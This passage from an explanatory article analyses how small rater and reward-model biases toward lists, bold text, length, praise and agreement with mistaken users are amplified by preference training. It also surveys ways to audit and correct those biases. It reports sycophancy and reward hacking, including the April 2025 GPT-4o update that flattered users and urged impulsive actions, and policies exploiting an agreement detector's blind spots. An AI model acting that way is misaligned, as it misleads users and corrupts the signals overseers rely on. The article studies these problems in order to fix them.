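where m_1 and m_0 are the averages of e^(r/λ) among responses with and without the feature. Put another way, training multiplies the odds of the feature by m_1/m_0, which reduces to e^(Δr/λ) when the rest of the reward is independent.

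Theorem 2 covers weak optimization. When λ is large, e^(r/λ) is close to 1 + r/λ, so the change is approximately

p(1 − p) × mean reward gap / λ.

With p = 1/2, a mean gap of 0.12 and λ = 1, this is three percentage points. Theorem 4 equates the mean gap with the average log-odds of raters' choices, so together the results link the direction of a rater bias to the direction in which the policy starts to move.

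The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a feature in half of the responses but only 0.01 for a feature in 1% of them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the reference policy is confident of the facts and almost never agrees with a mistaken user, which is correct for weak optimization. Under stronger optimization, a rare feature grows slowly at first and then faster, because its growth rate depends on its current share. In the first table, a feature that started at 1% reached 10% with λ = 0.05.

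*From Lists to Emojis* claims that policies can exploit formatting more easily than they can improve content, and the same factor helps explain why. Suppose the reference policy uses lists in 27% of its responses but finds a correct proof in one of 10,000. With λ = 0.2, a reward gap of 0.12 in favor of lists raises their share to 40%. A gap of 0.85 in favor of correct proofs, about seven times as large, raises their share only to 0.7%.

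### Rare high scores can reverse the direction

As λ falls, e^(r/λ) gives more and more weight to the highest rewards, so a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh the average. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example in which one group always gets the same reward and the other occasionally gets a much higher one.

Consider an example with numbers close to those used here. Half of the responses agree with a user's mistake, and each scores 0.12. Most corrections score 0, but one in a hundred explains the error so well that it scores 2. Corrections therefore average 0.02, which is 0.10 less than agreeing responses. Training with λ = 1 raises the share of agreeing responses slightly, to 51%. With λ = 0.5, the share falls to 45%, and with λ = 0.2, it falls to less than 1%.

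The reversal is sharper with best-of-N. A set of 16 responses includes an exceptional correction only 8% of the time, so the developer keeps an agreeing response the other 92% of the time. A set of 1,000 almost always includes one, so the developer keeps an agreeing response less than 1% of the time.

Strong optimization can also increase agreement when weak optimization would reduce it. This can happen if corrections have the higher average reward but a few agreeing responses score extremely well, perhaps because of reward model errors. The mean gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of the change only when optimization is weak or the two groups have similarly shaped reward distributions.

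Shapira and colleagues tested whether the mean gap predicts the direction in practice. They split the prompts by whether the mean gap favored agreement or correction, using gaps they had already measured on responses that a language model wrote under instructions. They then used the same reward model to apply best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different language model. As N grew, the share of selected responses that agreed with the user rose on prompts where the gap favored agreement and fell on prompts where it favored correction.

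Dividing the prompts this way didn't guarantee the result, because the instructed responses could have differed in style from the ordinary ones and rare high scores could have reversed the direction. But the test starts from a measured reward gap, so it provides no evidence about whether rater bias or missing knowledge created that gap.

The researchers also compared the second language model with a public version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The public version agreed with mistaken users more often across all prompts. The mean reward gaps don't fully explain this, because they favored correcting the user on 60–70% of prompts. Larger gaps on the remaining prompts could account for the increase, or the public version may have been trained on different rewards from the ones the researchers measured.

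### Features that come in degrees

A response either has a list or doesn't, but it can always be longer or contain another compliment. A small reward for each extra word or compliment adds up to a large reward gap if the policy adds many of them.

Scale AI's raw win rates implied a reward of about 0.12 for every 200 extra tokens. Suppose a reward model learns this relationship, and the lengths of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200 tokens. The best policy's responses are then longer on average by 0.12/λ standard deviations, which is 24 tokens with λ = 1, 240 tokens with λ = 0.1 and 480 tokens with λ = 0.05. With λ = 0.05, the average response is longer than 99% of the reference policy's responses.

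The result is more extreme if very long responses are more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Suppose lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 200 tokens, so that each additional 200 tokens makes a response less likely by a factor of e. Each additional 200 tokens then adds λ to the KL penalty and 0.12 to the reward. With λ = 0.2, the average length settles at 2.5 times its original value. If λ is 0.12 or less, the added reward always at least matches the added penalty, and only a limit on response length stops the growth.

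The outcome also depends on how the reward model scores lengths that raters never saw. Suppose one reward model adds 0.12 for every 200 tokens and another adds 0.12 for every doubling of length. Both give the same reward gap between a 200-token response and a 400-token one. With λ = 0.1 and exponentially distributed lengths, the per-doubling reward makes the average response 2.7 times as long, while the per-200-token reward makes it grow without limit. The two models are hard to distinguish using training pairs that differ by only a paragraph or two.

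Praise raises the same problem. Raters may slightly prefer an answer that opens with a compliment, but we can't infer from this how they would judge one with a compliment in every paragraph. If the reward model extrapolates from the first compliment, the policy can learn to add so many that raters would object. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research by Gao and colleagues on the general danger that optimizing against an imperfect learned reward can reduce the quality the reward was meant to measure.

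### Dividing rewards by their spread

Some training methods rescale the rewards for each prompt. In the widely used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive rescaled rewards more likely and those with negative ones less likely.

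The division enlarges small gaps on prompts where the responses are otherwise similar. If half of the group has a feature worth Δr and the other differences in reward have standard deviation s, the gap after division is

Δr / √(s² + Δr²/4).

| Other variation in reward (s) | Gap of 0.12 becomes | Gap of 0.01 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
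| 0.05 | 1.54 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the last row, responses with the feature get +1 and those without it get −1, whether the reward model's preference was strong or barely measurable. If seven responses in a group of eight have the feature, the gap after division is about 3.0, so the push against the one response without it is even stronger. Once all eight have it, the feature no longer affects training on that group.

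Within a group, the division multiplies quality and bias by the same factor, so it doesn't change which response scores highest. Across prompts, however, it gives less weight to those whose responses differ greatly in quality and more to those whose responses differ mainly in formatting. Dividing every reward in the dataset by one common standard deviation wouldn't shift weight between prompts, since it has the same effect as changing λ.

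### Lists and bold text in trained policies

*From Lists to Emojis* traces how a formatting bias passes from the reward model to the policy. Zhang and colleagues used the reward model that they had biased, with planted pairs, toward both bold text and lists. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold text and trained it in three ways.

For offline direct preference optimization (DPO), the starting model wrote five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the policy trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. For iterative DPO, the researchers split the prompts into three rounds and used the latest policy to write new responses in each round. They also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores the policy's own responses throughout training. For comparison, they included two public models that other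 developers trained from the same starting point with different reward models.

| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Public model, iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| Public model, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 100 and the odds of lists by 3.4, although the reward model had preferred the two formats about equally often in matched pairs. The figure for bold text is rough because it depends on a rate of 0.37%, which is only three responses to the 805 test prompts.

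Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger changes under iterative DPO and PPO to the policy continually finding new high-scoring responses. A weaker KL penalty may also have contributed. In iterative DPO, they replaced the reference policy with the latest policy after each round, so the penalty did not apply to changes from earlier rounds. In the ideal case, three rounds multiply the odds of a feature by e^(3Δr/λ). With λ = 0.1 and a reward gap Δr of 0.12, one round raises a feature from 50% to 77%, and three rounds raise it to 97%. This fits their finding that the first round of iterative DPO, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much bias as offline DPO with all 60,000. For PPO, they used an initial KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

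The experiment doesn't show that the planted pairs caused all of the extra formatting. One of the public models used bold text more often than any of the researchers' own policies, and the other used lists more often, although their reward models had no planted bias. In a separate test with a different starting model, even the reward model trained without bold text or lists increased the use of both, and planted pairs increased it further.

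Best-of-N had a milder effect in that second setting. With the reward model that favored both formats, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The odds of each rose by about 40%, much less than the odds of bold text rose in training.

The policies also improved in some ways. Iterative DPO raised the starting model's win rate from 10.2% to 33.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a length-adjusted benchmark judged by GPT-4. Part of this increase could come from the formatting itself, since GPT-4 strongly favored bold text in the researchers' matched pairs. Accuracy on grade-school math problems, which formatting shouldn't affect much, rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO but fell to 73.6% with PPO.

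### How a preference for familiar text reduces variety

A slight preference for predictable text has an unusual effect, because the reference policy's own probabilities determine which responses it favors. Substituting the reward that Zhang and colleagues assume in *Verbalized Sampling*, true quality plus α ln π_ref(y), into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(true quality/λ), with γ = 1 + α/λ.

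If raters have no preference for familiar text, α is 0 and γ is 1. Responses of equal quality then keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the more common responses become more likely while the rest become less likely, much as they do when a user lowers a language model's temperature.

Suppose a model can tell ten equally good jokes about coffee. It tells one of them 20% of the time and splits the other 80% evenly among the remaining nine. If raters choose a joke over one that is half as probable 53% of the time, α is about 0.17. With λ = 0.1, γ is 2.7 and the model tells the most common joke 50% of the time after training. With λ = 0.05, γ is 4.5 and the share is 81%, so the raters' slight preference has removed most of the variety.

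The derivation shows that a preference for familiar text is sufficient to reduce variety, but not how much of the loss in real models comes from this preference. The measured α of about 0.6 can't be used to estimate that share because it isn't on the scale this formula requires. Random errors in the reward model would also concentrate the policy on a few responses when λ is small, even if raters had no bias.

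*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, can leave its output less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset. The paper distinguishes this from preference optimization, which earlier research found to reduce variety, and notes that more preference data doesn't remove the cause of that reduction.

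Models can still produce much of this variety after training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with their probabilities instead of a single response. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two thirds of the diversity the model had before preference training. The method would work whether the narrowing came from raters' preferences or from some other part of training, so its success doesn't show which was the cause.

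### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

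The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable responses. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

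This explanation is consistent with a simple calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the main reward scores agreeing responses 0.12 lower than corrections and user ratings score them 0.48 higher. If user ratings make up 40% of the combined reward, the gap changes from −0.12 to +0.12. Both gaps are small, but with λ = 0.05 and a reference policy that agrees half of the time, optimization turns this change into a rise in the share of agreeing responses from 8% to 92%.

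OpenAI didn't publish figures showing how large the reward gaps were or how strongly it optimized against them. Its account also doesn't describe a test that removed one change at a time. Users' memory settings may have contributed to the sycophancy in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. A thumbs-up rating isn't a choice between two responses, so the Bradley-Terry calculation may not describe how the ratings became a reward.

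In this episode, training changes that had each passed their own tests combined to produce a large, unwanted shift in a deployed model within one update. Given OpenAI's explanation, user feedback likely contributed. The explanation is weaker evidence that a rater bias of only a few points was responsible, because users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and their preference for agreeable responses may have been much stronger than a few points.

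## How can a consistent shift be detected and removed?

A developer who suspects that raters favor a particular feature can test for it with pairs of responses that differ only in that feature. Detecting a three-point shift this way takes about 2,200 independent comparisons. Removing the bias is harder, because most corrections also change the scores of good answers.

### How many comparisons an audit needs

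Suppose raters choose the version with the feature with probability p. Auditors usually accept a 5% chance of flagging a feature that has no effect (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of catching a real shift (the power). The number of comparisons they need is then

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two chances.

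| Shift from 50% | Comparisons for one feature | Comparisons per feature when testing 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 190 | 370 |
| 5 points | 780 | 1,500 |
| 3 points | 2,200 | 4,100 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 37,300 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because each additional test increases the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 20 harmless features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. Testing each at the 0.25% level keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting three-point shifts then takes about 83,000 comparisons in total. Randomly varying all 20 features in the same pairs would reduce this to fewer than 9,000, provided that their effects are additive.

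Most audits are much smaller. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 human judgments per feature. If those judgments were independent, they would reliably reveal a shift of about eight points, but would reveal a three-point shift less than a fifth of the time. Correlated judgments increase the number of comparisons needed. With the cluster size and correlation that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use as an illustration, that number rises from 2,200 to about 46,000.

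A reward model can learn a bias that such an audit misses. If a feature differs in a fifth of 100,000 training pairs, training estimates its weight from 20,000 comparisons, and a gap of 0.12 is more than eight standard errors from zero. An audit of 500 comparisons would detect the same bias only about 27% of the time. Training also has no significance threshold, so it fits any lean in the data, even one that can't be distinguished from chance.

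Matched pairs are better for finding a bias than for measuring its size in ordinary data. When nothing else differs, raters may follow even a faint preference for lists nearly every time. To measure the effect in ordinary data, an auditor could take two different answers and add a list to one of them at random, but this requires more data. If the two answers differ in quality by 2 units of log-odds, a bias of 0.12 units raises the rate at which raters choose the answer with the list by only 1.3 percentage points, and detecting that takes over 12,000 comparisons.

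### What ordinary records can reveal

Developers often test a reward model on choices they held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test can't reveal a bias if the same population of raters made the held-out choices. Correcting the bias can even lower the model's score. On otherwise even pairs, a reward model that has learned a three-point bias predicts 53% of the held-out choices correctly, compared with 50% for a model without the bias.

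One proposed method is to look for changes in raters' choices over time. If strain alters their preferences, their choices should drift during long sessions or after a run of distressing prompts, and the drift should remain after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. Public datasets often lack the rater identities and work histories needed to check this. The method also can't detect a constant bias, such as a steady preference for longer answers, because it produces no drift.

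A proposed audit for outsiders would test model output on 200 prompts in four categories, including grief, loneliness and neutral questions, with at least five responses per prompt. Researchers would measure, for example, how early a response validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers before suggesting help. The planned pilot compares three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. A difference between stages would show that the measurements can detect a change in style, but it wouldn't show that strained raters caused the change.

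### Estimating the effect and leaving it out

Once a developer has named a feature, the simplest correction is to include it as a separate term when fitting the choices:

P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ(f_A − f_B)).

Here f is the value of the feature, γ is its estimated effect, and s is the rest of the score. The developer fits s and γ together, then uses only s as the reward. LMSYS adjusts the Chatbot Arena rankings in the same way, with chatbot strengths in place of s.

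As an example of the adjustment working, suppose that in every pair exactly one response is correct and exactly one has a list, and that the correct response has the list in 70% of pairs. Correctness adds 0.85 to the log-odds that raters choose a response, and a list adds 0.12. Raters then choose a correct response with a list 72.5% of the time (log-odds of 0.85 + 0.12 = 0.97) and a correct response without one 67.5% of the time (0.85 − 0.12 = 0.73).

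Responses with lists win 0.7 × 72.5% + 0.3 × 32.5%, or 60.5%, of comparisons. Ignoring correctness, that win rate suggests a list is worth 0.43, more than three times its true effect, because lists tend to appear in correct responses. The joint fit separates the effects of correctness and lists. Correctness is worth (0.97 + 0.73)/2 = 0.85, and a list is worth (0.97 − 0.73)/2 = 0.12. When the developer drops the list term, correct responses lead by 0.85 with or without a list.

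The same procedure can do harm when the feature is correlated with a quality that the developer hasn't measured. Suppose raters don't care about length but value worked steps at 0.85, so an answer with them beats one without them 70% of the time. In 80% of pairs the longer answer has the steps, and in the other 20% the shorter answer has them and the longer one is padded. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62% of the time, and a regression that includes length but not worked steps gives length a coefficient of 0.49.

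If the reward model can't detect worked steps, everything it has learned about them is in the length term, so removing that term leaves every pair tied. If the model can detect them, and the developer subtracts 0.49 from longer answers based on the separate regression, an answer with worked steps leads by 0.36 instead of 0.85. With the same subtraction, a longer answer whose extra detail is worth 0.30 scores 0.19 below a shorter, less useful one.

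Raters' choices look the same whether they like length itself or the extra steps that longer answers include. LMSYS acknowledges that deciding which variables are confounders, and so which ones the regression should remove, is partly a matter of interpretation. Matched pairs that differ only in padding would help, but they can't settle every case because some explanations can't be both complete and short.

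### Deleting pairs and splitting the score

Deleting every pair that contains the feature leaves no comparisons from which the reward model can learn the feature's weight. The model keeps whatever preference for the feature it inherited from its base model or inferred from related features, so the weight isn't necessarily zero.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang and colleagues deleted the training pairs that contained bold text or lists. After deletion, their reward model preferred bold in 57.5% of matched pairs in one experiment and 49.0% in another. Each experiment used only 200 test pairs, so the evidence that a preference for bold survived is weak. The drawbacks are clearer, since deletion removed 57% of the training pairs and lowered accuracy in all four RewardBench categories.

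They also tested a reward model with two outputs, or heads, adapting a method that three of them had earlier helped develop for length. One head is meant to score quality and the other to score format. Training fits the sum of the two to the choices, as in ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and adds the loss

|correlation of the quality score with the format count| − correlation of the format score with the format count.

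The format count is, for example, the number of bold words. Minimizing this loss moves the effect of formatting out of the quality score, which the developer then uses alone. (The paper states that it evaluates with the format score, presumably a slip, since that score is the one trained to follow formatting.)

Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of responses, so many training batches contain none and the correlation becomes unstable. The researchers therefore batched pairs with the format together and skipped the extra loss in batches without it. The table shows win rates in matched pairs and accuracy on RewardBench, both in percent. The researchers removed RewardBench pairs in which only one response had the format.

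| Method | Bold wins | List wins | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Deleting pairs with either format | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |
| Two heads for bold, ungrouped | 56.0 | – | 84.2 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| Two heads for bold, grouped | 54.5 | – | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
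| Two heads for both, grouped | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

With grouping, the method removed nearly all of the measured bias with almost no loss of accuracy. But it needs a way to count each format, which is easy for bold words and much harder for flattery.

It can also overcorrect in principle. Suppose better answers use lists more often, with a correlation of 0.2 between quality and having a list. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and half of the answers have a list, a quality score can only be uncorrelated with lists if it subtracts 0.4 from every answer with a list (0.2 × 1 / 0.5). Adding a list to an answer would then lower its reward, even if nothing else changed. This doesn't seem to have happened here, since answers with lists still won slightly more than half of the matched pairs.

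### The smallest penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction for sycophancy that applies to the reward used in policy training. For a prompt x in which the user expresses a false belief, they require the trained policy to agree with the user no more often than the reference policy does. Among the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to π*, the policy that ordinary training would produce.

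Let p be the share of agreeing responses under the reference policy, a* the share under π*, and a the share under some other policy π. The divergence between π and π* splits into three parts:

KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(a ‖ a*) + a KL(π_1 ‖ π*_1) + (1 − a) KL(π_0 ‖ π*_0),

where the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the distributions among agreeing and correcting responses. The last two parts vanish if π keeps the relative probabilities that training gave to the responses within each group. If a* is greater than p, the first part is smallest when a = p. So the best policy lowers the overall share of agreement to p and changes nothing else.

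Subtracting a constant c(x) from the reward of every agreeing response does exactly this. The odds of agreement after ordinary training are p m_1 / ((1 − p) m_0), where m_1 and m_0 are again the averages of e^(r/λ) among agreeing and correcting responses under the reference policy. The penalty multiplies these odds by e^(−c(x)/λ). Setting the result equal to the original odds, p/(1 − p), gives their Theorem 6:

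c(x) = max{0, λ ln(m_1 / m_0)}.

The paper proves this with Lagrange multipliers, but the shorter argument is enough for a feature that is either present or absent. If agreement adds 0.12 and the rest of the reward has the same distribution in both groups, c(x) is 0.12 for every λ. Otherwise, c(x) depends on λ. In the earlier example where one correction in a hundred scores 2, the penalty is 0.06 with λ = 1 and zero with λ = 0.5. It is zero at λ = 0.5 because the exceptional corrections already keep agreement down.

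Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation and may not generalize to new prompts, so the paper also describes a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. The single penalty controls only the average rate of agreement. Suppose agreement adds 0.24 to the reward on half of the prompts and nothing on the rest, and the reference policy agrees half of the time. With λ = 0.1, a single penalty of 0.12 keeps average agreement at 50%, but agreement rises to 77% on the prompts where it adds reward and falls to 23% on the others.

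The correction needs a reliable way to detect agreement. It must also apply only where the user is wrong, or the policy will learn to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting agreement with a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads it from a model's internal activations. They warn that soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality because people often imply their opinions, and that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

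Penalizing detected agreement can increase total agreement if the detector misses even a small share of it. Suppose the detector misses a tenth of agreeing responses, all of a similar, subtle kind. Agreement earns 0.12 in reward, λ is 0.05 and the reference policy agrees half of the time. With a penalty of 0.12 on detected agreement, true agreement rises from 50% to 67%, while the share that the detector reports falls from 45% to 30%. A developer who used the same detector to check the result would wrongly conclude that the correction had reduced agreement below the reference policy's level.

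Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction empirically. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That result supports penalties in general, but it doesn't show that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. The theorem's correction also doesn't reduce agreement already present in the reference policy.

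### Adding pairs that contradict the bias

In counterfactual data augmentation, developers add training pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to exaggerate length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, labeled the exaggerated versions as worse, and fine-tuned their reward models on the result. On average, the share of test pairs in which the models contradicted the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often the models and people favored the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

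The models' disagreement with people fell on average across the five features, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The average fall for length, jargon and vagueness was therefore about 14 points. People had liked structured responses, so training the models to reject them overcorrected. With only 100 human-labeled pairs per feature, changes of four or five points could also be partly due to chance.

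Adding too many counterexamples can reverse a bias in a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 10,000 pairs are evenly matched except for one feature, and the response with the feature wins in 5,300 of them, which gives a fitted reward gap of 0.12. Adding 600 similar pairs in which the response with the feature always loses makes its wins and losses equal and brings the gap to zero. Adding 2,000 such pairs instead changes the gap to −0.23. A developer who doesn't know the size of the bias can't know how many pairs to add.

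A more cautious option is to add matched pairs in which the feature wins half the time. With 10,000 of these pairs, the gap falls to 0.06. It never reaches zero, but it can't change sign. This assumes the reward model treats the edited pairs like natural ones. If it learns to recognize the edits, the original bias may remain in ordinary responses.

Fixing one set of biases can also leave another unchanged or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues compared FsfairX with OffsetBias, a reward model that other researchers had fine-tuned from FsfairX on data meant to counter several biases, but not formatting bias. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5% of matched pairs, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

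### Correcting a finished reward model

Zhu and colleagues correct a reward model that overrates one chatbot's responses. They have that chatbot and a reference chatbot answer the same 20,000 prompts. They then add a constant to the overrated chatbot's scores, chosen so that its average predicted win rate matches the rate implied by Chatbot Arena. They relabel each pair using the adjusted scores and continue training on the new labels.

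After extra training with corrected labels, five reward models averaged 0.74 points higher accuracy than the original models on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to content and resistance to style. They averaged 0.64 points higher than after the same training with uncorrected labels. The model with the largest initial mismatch gained 1.6 points, while the model with by far the smallest mismatch lost 0.3. On the benchmark's hardest comparisons, accuracy fell for three of the five models.

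The method works without anyone naming a feature, but it uses Arena votes as the standard. A reward model that matched those votes perfectly would also reproduce the voters' preference for length and formatting. The same constant also applies to all of one chatbot's responses, so it doesn't identify which of their properties were over-rewarded, and this has to be inferred during further training.

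### Features nobody has named

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) search for biases without starting from a list of candidates. A language model reads two responses that the reward model has scored and proposes specific behaviors that might explain the difference in score. The method then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The researchers then train the language model to prefer explanations that passed.

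On FsfairX, 48% of the best trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. More than half still failed, so a proposed bias needs checking before anyone acts on it. The tests also cover only the reward model, so they don't establish whether raters share its preference.

To correct the biases they find, He and colleagues insert the over-rewarded behavior into responses that people had rejected and fine-tune the reward model on these pairs. They report that the corrected models gave less undeserved credit to superficial features (less reward hacking) and that general ability was largely unchanged. Because the preferred responses are also better in substance, the reward model can fit the new pairs partly by giving more weight to substance. But the behavior appears only in the rejected responses, so the model could learn to penalize it even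 where it is useful.

### Changing how raters judge

Developers can also try to keep the bias out of the data by having raters assess specific qualities before giving an overall verdict. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, than in AlpacaEval, where it had given only a general preference. Preferred responses were 13% longer than the others in UltraFeedback and 36% longer in AlpacaEval. However, the datasets contain different prompts and responses, and the rater was a language model, so this is only suggestive evidence about how to instruct human raters.

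Another approach is to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favor answers that match their own beliefs, so someone who writes a prompt containing a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that endorses it. An independent rater is less likely to hold the same misconception. They did not test this. Researchers could test it directly by having prompt writers and independent raters judge the same pairs of responses. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 4,400 choices from each group.

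Independent labeling also has drawbacks. A stranger may not know what the writer meant or which answer solved the problem, and independent labeling wouldn't help with misconceptions that most people share or with a general liking for polite agreement. Shapira and colleagues also see promise in replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by other models. But the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges chose sycophantic responses more often than people did.

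### Who decides that a preference is a bias

All of these methods need a standard for what the reward should be, and researchers use different ones. Zhang and colleagues expect an unbiased reward model to choose each version of a matched pair about half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues expect it to choose as people do. Their reward models preferred structured responses in 89.5% of pairs, which is a severe bias compared with an even split but close to correct compared with human preference.

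An even split makes sense only if the feature has no value. Lists help readers follow a recipe, so a reward model indifferent to them would give worse guidance on recipes. Using human preference as the standard avoids that mistake, but then any bias that people share doesn't count as a bias. Shapira and colleagues have a firmer standard for factual sycophancy, because whether the user's belief is false doesn't depend on what raters like. That standard is harder to apply to relationship advice or a request for comfort.

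Automated searches still require a judgment about which behaviors affect quality. He and colleagues keep the discovered behaviors that appear unrelated to substantive quality, so the outcome depends on who or what does the filtering. A warm opening might count as padding in an answer about tax law but as part of the answer in a conversation about grief.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask whose preferences, and in what state, should define the goal of training. A lonely user may want immediate validation, a clinician may recommend a reply that turns to practical help sooner, and the user might agree with the clinician a week later. More comparisons would measure each of these preferences more precisely, but the developer would still have to choose which one to reward.
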